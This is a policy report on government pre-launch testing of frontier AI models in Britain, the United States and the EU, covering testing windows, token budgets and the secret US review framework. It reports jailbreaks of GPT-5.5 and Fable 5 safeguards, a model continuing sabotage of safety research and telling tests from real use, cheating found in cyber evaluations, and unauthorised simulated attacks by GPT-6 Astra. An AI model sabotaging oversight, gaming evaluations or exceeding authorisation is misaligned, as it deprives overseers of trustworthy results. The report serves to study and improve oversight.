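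Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks as a safety measure, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Two weeks would be enough time to complete the first tier of UK AISI's 2024 testing scheme, but not all three tiers.

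### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. The institute considered the simulations weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

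CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is not directly comparable because it combined cyber with software, science, reasoning and mathematics. UK AISI estimated that the same model was five months behind on its short cyber tasks. On the 32-step attack, however, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not the leading cyber model of its time. The size of the gap depends on the skill measured as well as on the models.

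Because of the gap, testing a closed model gives governments early warning about open ones. If UK AISI learns in February that a new closed model can carry out a certain kind of attack, it can expect a freely downloadable model to manage something similar between June and September. Defenders can use the time before then to fix weaknesses. A government that loses access to a leading American model before launch therefore also gets less warning about later open-weight models.

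The largest recent advances may not spread on that schedule. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack. If the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. Kimi K3 had already finished the same attack once by late July, but it was much less reliable and far behind at exploiting browser flaws. UK AISI's estimate compared open models with closed ones released up to February, and the institute warned that it could not be used to predict whether open models would match the April advances.

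Untested open-weight releases matter for coverage because of who can use them, even if they reveal few capabilities that tested closed models have not already shown. The American models in the Kimi K3 comparison were tested with their safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards may get more help from a weaker open model. UK AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could also afford many more attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model.

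Chinese releases also limit how high coverage can go under voluntary agreements with American companies. If neither institute tested any of the 28 Chinese flagships before launch, testing every release from the five American developers would cover only 49 of 77 releases, or 64%. For 2026 alone, the maximum would be 22 of 36, or 61%. Some of the Chinese flagships are closed models, so open weights account for only part of this shortfall. But missed tests of open-weight models are the hardest to make up for later, because a government can still test a model after its weights are released but can no longer get it changed or withdrawn.

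## How long testers had and what they could finish

Developers and institutes rarely publish how long a government test lasted, and the few known times are short. Testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and a few days with the final safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers who study outside access recommend at least four working weeks. UK AISI did produce detailed findings on GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 before their launches. But it could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when that model went on sale.

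### Published testing windows

A testing window runs from the day testers receive a model to the day it launches. The table covers ten government tests. It lists hours of work where a developer published those instead of access dates.

| Release | Test | Time published |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | joint British and American test | none known |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | joint British and American test | none known |
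| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep 2025) | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.5 (23 Apr 2026) | UK AISI, cyber capabilities | none |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, cyber safeguards | six hours' work on one attack, no access dates |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI, cyber | none |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI, biology | none |
| Claude Mythos 5 (9 Jun 2026) | UK AISI, cyber capabilities | none |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI, alignment | none |
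| Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun 2026) | UK AISI, cyber safeguards | a few hours, then about two more days, unfinished at launch |

The length of the testing window is unknown for eight of the ten tests. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which took it from Anthropic's system card. The paper also reports that outside evaluators, whom it does not name, had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Governments are confirmed to have tested seven Anthropic and OpenAI flagships, and the window is unknown for five of them: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

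SecureBio, a private tester, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, finishing two weeks before launch. OpenAI's system card has no testing dates for UK AISI or CAISI, but if they received the model when SecureBio did, they had about three weeks. Publishing testing dates after a launch seems to do little harm, since OpenAI published SecureBio's.

Testers were already short of time in 2024. Charnock and colleagues cite the joint report on o1 to support their view that longer testing windows would allow clearer conclusions. That limitation applied to the test as a whole, whereas the statements from 2026 identify a particular repair that UK AISI could not check and an attack that it had not finished developing. The record has too few dates to show whether windows became shorter between 2024 and 2026.

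### The unverified fix in GPT-5.5

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Experts developed it in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model used software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

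OpenAI also hired outside testers to attack the safeguards. It reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak verified in those campaigns. This is somewhat reassuring, but the system card gives no result for UK AISI's own attack against the final configuration, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix worked. Rerunning a known attack should take much less time than finding it, so a short delay to the launch might have been enough to find out.

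### The unfinished test of Fable 5

Anthropic gave UK AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful requests. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still modifying the attack at launch and thought the changes might make it succeed. UK AISI described its findings as "interim results from a compressed testing window".

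Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so a two- or three-day test could not show whether they would.

Private testers spent more time looking for jailbreaks, though mostly on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and no universal one. Results also depended on the testers' skill. Another outside partner, which had the same final version as UK AISI, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests.

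The six hours spent on GPT-5.5 and the more than two days spent on Fable 5 don't show which company's safeguards are stronger. UK AISI had to adapt its methods substantially for the Fable 5 test, and it warned that the time it spent did not measure the strength of the safeguards.

### What the MP and the minister got right

Maynard put both cases to Narayan at the Business and Trade Committee in July. His account of GPT-5.5 matches OpenAI's system card, but his account of the Anthropic models was too broad. He applied the phrase about interim results to all of UK AISI's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the institute had used it only for Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

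UK AISI reached conclusions in its other two tests of the release. In the cyber test, Mythos 5 finished the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. On a newer simulation with some basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23, which no model had passed. It did not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured business networks once it was inside them.

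In its alignment test, UK AISI placed models partway through a task in which they had apparently already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. It never started such sabotage unprompted. The institute was unsure what this meant for ordinary use, partly because a model might never encounter such a situation.

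Narayan correctly replied that the institute had evaluated the models, but he did not address either of Maynard's examples, the unverified fix and the unfinished attack. His claim that Britain got an early first look could be true of the early versions of Mythos 5 that UK AISI tested, but it is harder to reconcile with the test of Fable 5's final safeguards.

### Where the time goes

Testers first have to get the model working with their own tools. For long tasks they need a scaffold, software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its progress. A wrong setting can make a capable model look weak or, as with GPT-5.5, make a safeguard test meaningless. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build scaffolds for a particular model or rerun failed tests.

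What testers found also depended on which version of a model they had. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by UK AISI researchers, reports that the institute tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to finish both the 32-step attack and the industrial control simulation. On the 32-step attack, the institute credited Mythos Preview with three successes in ten attempts in April and six by June. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but testing only the earlier checkpoint would have missed the industrial control result.

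Testers then try to find out everything the model can do. Refusals make this harder, so OpenAI gave both institutes a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. CAISI's cyber specialists mostly used the launch version and switched to the other when it refused. They found a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without refusing. SecureBio had the filters turned off, but the model still refused so often in one test that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions.

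Testers also need to repeat each test, because a model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, UK AISI had about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing ten failures in a row and reporting that the model couldn't finish the attack. With five attempts, the chance would have been 59%.

On UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level ones at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. The ranges overlap, and UK AISI said GPT-5.5's overall lead on these tasks was within the margin of error.

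Staff must also check how a model reached its answers. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score can therefore be misleading until a person or another program has examined the record of the attempt.

Safeguards are often among the last parts of a product to be finished, which leaves little time to test them. Even a small change to them can add days to testers' work. Trajectory Labs had found a way past an early version of Fable 5's safeguards, and needed five days of work to adapt that method to the launch version.

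After a developer fixes a weakness, testers have to try the old attack again and look for variations that still work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. By that standard, UK AISI's finding on GPT-5.5's safeguards lapsed when OpenAI updated those safeguards, and the institute had no valid result to replace it.

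Testers who have worked on earlier versions of a product can achieve more in a window of a few days than newcomers could. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both institutes several versions of their safeguards over time, along with details of the design, known weaknesses and scores from the filters. Earlier experience helps most when a new model resembles the last one. Fable 5 was different enough that UK AISI had to rework its methods.

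### How the computing budget changes the result

A test can also understate a model's ability if testers stop the model too soon. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the words or parts of words that AI models read and write, a model can use on each attempt. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published by early July 2026, showed how much that limit affects the result.

About 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

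The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

| Measure | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
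|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the leading models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models made better use of extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A government relying on tests with the smaller budget would underestimate both what current models could do and how fast later ones were likely to improve.

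McFadyen and colleagues report that the experiments covered up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. In the cyber tests, models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded but no hints about partial progress. The researchers deliberately used simple methods that would work on any model, so a determined attacker might get more from the same number of tokens.

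Extra tokens didn't help on a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The gains were largest where a model could check its own work, for example by running code. Cyber and software engineering are the only fields in which the institute has tested the link between a task's length and the tokens it needs.

Thorough testing becomes expensive quickly. In earlier cyber tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *s* is the success rate at a budget of *T* tokens and *k* is the gain from one doubling, then the rate at a larger budget *B* is roughly

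*s* + *k* × log2(*B*/*T*).

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million takes a little over four doublings. Gaining as much again as from a single doubling would take a limit of 100 million tokens, and the next gain of that size would take 200 million. The cyber set in McFadyen and colleagues' paper has 71 short tasks. Five attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model, compared with about 0.9 billion at the 2.5 million limit. The actual total would be smaller because an attempt ends when the model succeeds.

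Long attempts also take time. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't split one long attempt into several short ones without changing the test. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over several shorter attempts was least effective on tasks where a model works in a persistent computer environment, such as software engineering. They did not make this comparison for cyber tasks, which have a similar structure.

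Low limits can make sense in some tests. UK AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap when measuring long-term trends, because without it the latest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. The cap makes models from different years comparable, but it is a poor way to find out the most a new model can do.

By spring 2026, UK AISI was using much larger token budgets in its pre-launch tests. It tested GPT-5.5 with up to 50 million tokens on short tasks and 100 million on long simulations, and performance was still rising at both limits. It also expected that Mythos 5 would have done better with more tokens, so the published results for both models are best read as minimums. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The institute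 is now trying to predict the results of high-budget tests from lower-budget ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough.

### How much time and access researchers recommend

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, based on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

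| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | questions, answers and written reasoning; versions with fewer refusals | basic facts about training, settings and safeguards | at least 20 business days |
| 2 | also the probabilities behind each word, and further training on the testers' own data | also the developer's evaluation methods and more detailed settings | at least 20 business days |
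| 3 | also the model's full internal workings | also detailed training data and full internal test reports | more than 20 business days |

The authors suggest level 1 for minor updates or low-risk models, level 2 for large jumps in ability, and level 3 where a launch decision depends on the evaluation. They think leading companies could already offer level 2 safely. In January 2026 they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

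UK AISI's 2024 scheme supports a window of about twenty business days, which is close to the 30-day maximum in the American order of June 2026. That would cover the scheme's first two tiers, the automated tests and the manual follow-up, but leave little or no time for full red teaming or an uplift study. In less than a week, as with Sonnet 4.5, testers could run the automated tests but might not finish checking the results.

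Longer testing windows have drawbacks. Developers have to assign staff to help the testers and may have to delay a launch. In 2026 the typical gap between one developer's flagships was about ten weeks, so a four-week test would take up two-fifths of it. The model may also change during the test, leaving evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use. A sensible compromise would be to start capability tests on an early version and reserve several days at the end to test the final safeguards. The GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 tests both had problems at that last stage.

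Deeper access can partly make up for having less time. If testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, they need fewer repeated runs to get a precise estimate. UK AISI had this access for its alignment test of Mythos 5 and used it to make the test scenarios more realistic. The model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only when it was continuing earlier sabotage, and then in 1.3% of cases. When asked directly, though, it could tell real data from an imitation 84% of the time. Charnock and colleagues caution that access and time can't fully replace each other, because testers need time to use whatever access they receive.

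Deeper access also carries more risk for developers. Someone who can see a model's internal workings may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and a leak of known weaknesses would help attackers. The paper suggests that testers work through controlled connections or on the developer's premises, so that the model never leaves the company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. Auditors would see training processes, internal records and computing use, and would interview staff. Of the paper's four levels of assurance, the best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It also proposes that private auditors do most of this work, partly so that governments don't have to supply all the expertise and capacity.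 That would ease the load on the institutes, except in tests that need classified knowledge.

### Staff and budgets

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. The five American developers made 10 flagship releases that year, so the institute had about three researchers per release. The developers made 22 flagship releases between January and 5 December 2026, so UK AISI would have needed about 66 researchers to keep the same ratio.

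We have not checked UK AISI's staffing for 2026, nor CAISI's staffing or either institute's testing budget for either year, so we do not know whether the number of testers per release rose or fell. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that total funding for its Alignment Project had reached £27 million, but that money supports research grants and is little evidence of its capacity to test models.

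Headcount would be a rough measure in any case, because many of the institute's researchers work on other subjects, such as how AI persuades people or how to monitor AI systems inside companies. Better software also lets each tester do more, while longer tests and closer supervision add to the work.

The pause in UK AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July 2026 incident also limited the institute's testing for a time. GPT-6 Astra launched during the pause, so the institute's pre-release test of the model would have had to leave out those evaluations unless it had run them before the pause. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

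## Moves to formalise government access in the United States, Britain and the European Union

By December 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required developers to give a government access to their frontier models before launch. The United States had gone furthest towards a formal system. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework, and within four weeks his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Officials finished the framework in August but have not published it, so it is very hard to check whether it has led them to test more models.

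### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued the same day, presents it largely as a cybersecurity measure. Only one short section of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), deals with access to new models.

That section applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold. Officials had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring those abilities and setting the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. CAISI does not appear in the order, and NIST, its parent agency, has only a consulting role.

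Covered models could therefore include a smaller model built for cyber work. The order would not cover a flagship release that was poor at hacking, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order also called for a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it. Developers would also help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before public release, a common misreading. The difference matters because in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models to selected customers before the public. The order's wording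 fits the launch rule used for coverage.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model the day before launch and still be taking part. It does not list any tests that officials must run or require them to publish how many models they examine.

The order also includes a disclaimer that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm briefing by Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), the White House added on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

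### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in effect it removed the models from public access altogether. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

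The department seems to have acted on a report from Amazon that someone had jailbroken the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The decision also came after launch, disrupting customers already using the models.

UK AISI had tested this release beforehand and found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5. The release therefore counts as covered, but the American government still took it off the market because of a reported jailbreak. It is not clear whether the two jailbreaks were related, or whether American officials had seen the British findings. The episode shows that a government test did not protect a developer from later action, at least by a different government.

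### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, though it had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change as "bad news". According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default" but thought it was the best way to reach a wider release.

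On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. General release followed on 9 July.

These dates place the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June rather than 9 July, because the flagship count treats a release to selected customers as a launch. The five American developers therefore made 10 flagship releases in the first half of 2026 and 12 from July to 5 December, instead of 9 and 13. The total for the year stays at 22.

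It is less clear whether the government tested GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to officials before 26 June, which could mean anything from a slide presentation to hands-on testing. Officials might also have tested the model during the 13 days before general release, but a test that began then would not count as pre-deployment.

### The unpublished framework

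On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details of its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. At the White House the next day, officials briefed invited companies, including those three, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia.

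Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

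Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies will review them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). UK AISI received the final safeguards for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 late or in an unusable configuration, a problem that testing nearly finished models would address. It would also make the review more likely to delay a launch, since the developer would already have a finished product.

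During the review, models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though the reported wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most testing schemes don't cover.

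The administration's reasons for keeping the framework secret have shifted. Officials cited national security and the document's changing nature, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). On 3 August the White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified but that this was no reason to "broadcast" it. By the end of October, the government was withholding it partly under an exemption for classified information.

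That came out in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the White House framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Five days later, the nonprofit narrowed its request to records of the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

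On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

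Even the companies involved may not have a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that those briefed were "essentially relying on memory". Without a copy, a developer will find it harder to know what it has agreed to, or to object if officials later ask for more.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, is a critic of the secrecy, but he told The Daily Signal that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark. He saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, because publishing the steps of the review, the length of access and the agencies involved would not help anyone build a more dangerous model.

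### Voluntary review or licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It says that no single step created a licensing system, but that the June withdrawal showed every other developer what the government could do. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted restrictions it plainly did not want and waited for approval before a full launch. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, repeats the licensing description, but Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgments.

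The text of the order supports the official view. A company may decline to submit a model, and the order gives officials no power to block the launch if it does. The June withdrawal used export control law, which predates the order and does not depend on it. The Anthropic case also only partly fits the licensing argument. If the reported jailbreak prompted the controls, the government was responding to a weakness in a released product rather than punishing a company for skipping a review. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

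The framework is legally voluntary, but by July 2026 a developer with a strong cyber model had good reason to think it could lose the launch if it went ahead against the government's wishes. The public evidence for this covers two companies' models over about four weeks. It is stronger evidence that Washington controlled the release of that summer's most capable closed models than that it ran a general licensing system. The senior official who told Politico in September that American testing came first for "every new frontier model" made the broader claim more plausible, though he was describing the order of testing and not a power to refuse release.

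A proper licensing system would also give developers protections they lack here, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight in a civilian agency. Others object to the control itself. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected the closed-door approach to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's, and RANE warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

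### Whether the framework raised coverage

The five American developers made ten flagship releases between the White House briefing on 4 August and 5 December 2026. If the official's statement to Politico was accurate, American testers examined all ten before launch. None has a confirmed American test so far, but the system cards for most of them have not been searched for one.

The framework probably changed less for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI than for Meta, because those four already had testing agreements with CAISI by May. Meta had none, but it attended the August briefing, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Meta released its next flagship after the briefing week, Muse Wonder, in October. No public statement shows that Meta submitted the model for testing, but if it did, the framework extended testing to a developer outside the announced agreements.

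Secrecy may have kept other companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the process. Smaller developers also told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". That could give smaller developers a commercial reason to take part if they could learn how to do so.

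The framework does not extend coverage to Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington, and it excludes open models from any country. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending it to open models. That could bring in American open-weight releases, but Chinese developers would still have little reason to submit a model.

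The framework has made tests harder to count. The earlier American agreements involved a named institute, whose work sometimes appeared in system cards and NIST announcements. Under the new arrangement, several agencies may share the testing, and nobody has said which will report it. The White House had also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes that instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

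The total number of covered models is now also harder to establish, because the threshold for coverage is secret. An official could truthfully claim that the government had reviewed 100% of covered models, and outsiders would be unable to check the claim or tell whether it meant three models or thirty. Publishing the threshold would help but wouldn't be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, whether a compute figure or a classified capability score, should only be a first screen. Regulators would still need to look at how widely a model is deployed, whether its weights are open and how much later training has changed it.

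Winning the lawsuit would not give Protect Democracy a count of the models tested, because none of the four kinds of record it requested is a list or total. The framework's text might show which models are eligible for review, but measuring coverage also requires knowing which ones the government received and when.

### The British argument over compulsory testing

Britain has debated the narrower question of whether Parliament should require developers to hand over models. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that UK AISI had won its access through expertise, not law. Companies share models with the institute because its testers find weaknesses that the companies want to fix. Britain had got early access to leading American models without a statute, which supported his argument.

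MPs replied that a company can refuse access that depends on goodwill, and that the institute cannot stop a launch whatever it finds. Events in the following months supported the first point. Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access, and a White House request then interrupted British access to other models. The institute had lost none of its expertise, which gives developers a reason to cooperate but does not outweigh a request from their own government.

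A law might not have secured those models. Britain could require access before a model goes on sale there, but a developer could launch in the United States first or leave Britain out. If the American government had asked a company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would have had to choose between the two governments, and its offices, staff and computers are mostly in America. Good testing also requires help from developers that is difficult to write into a statute. UK AISI has relied on them for versions of models with fewer refusals and for details of how their safeguards work.

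MPs' two complaints also call for different remedies. Parliament could require developers to provide access for a fixed period before launch without giving anyone the power to block a release. This would increase coverage and make it easier to count. A power to block releases would be a much larger step because it would need a standard for what counts as too dangerous, and UK AISI has declined even to certify models as safe.

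A British parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out a plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

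Independent checks could include government testing before launch, but an agreement on principles would not by itself oblige a company to provide a model. Because of the order in which the government has chosen to act, UK AISI is likely to depend on voluntary access through at least part of 2027. There is still a reasonable case for that order, because the main obstacle in September came from another government and only an agreement with that government could remove it.

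### What the European Union can demand

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three, but they do not give it access to models before launch. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. This notice can arrive before launch. The developer must also evaluate the model for systemic risks, but can do so itself.

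The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether it complies with the Act when the developer's information is not enough to judge. It can demand access to the model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are meant for investigating particular concerns and do not establish routine examination of models. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer offers only to a few customers elsewhere.

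Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards around the time of its launch. Officials can use the report to check the developer's reasoning, but not to discover a jailbreak that the developer missed.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. The European Commission could not enforce the EU's AI Act rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, so it had to negotiate for access. On 1 June, 55 days after the launch, it confirmed an access agreement with Anthropic, PPC Land reported. Any European test under that agreement would have come too late to count as pre-deployment, and the agreement does not show that testing took place.

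Eleven days later, the United States put its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were newer than the model in the Commission's agreement, so the controls may not have affected it. But a European right to inspect a model is of limited use if the American government can stop the developer from sharing it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners under the American framework. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.
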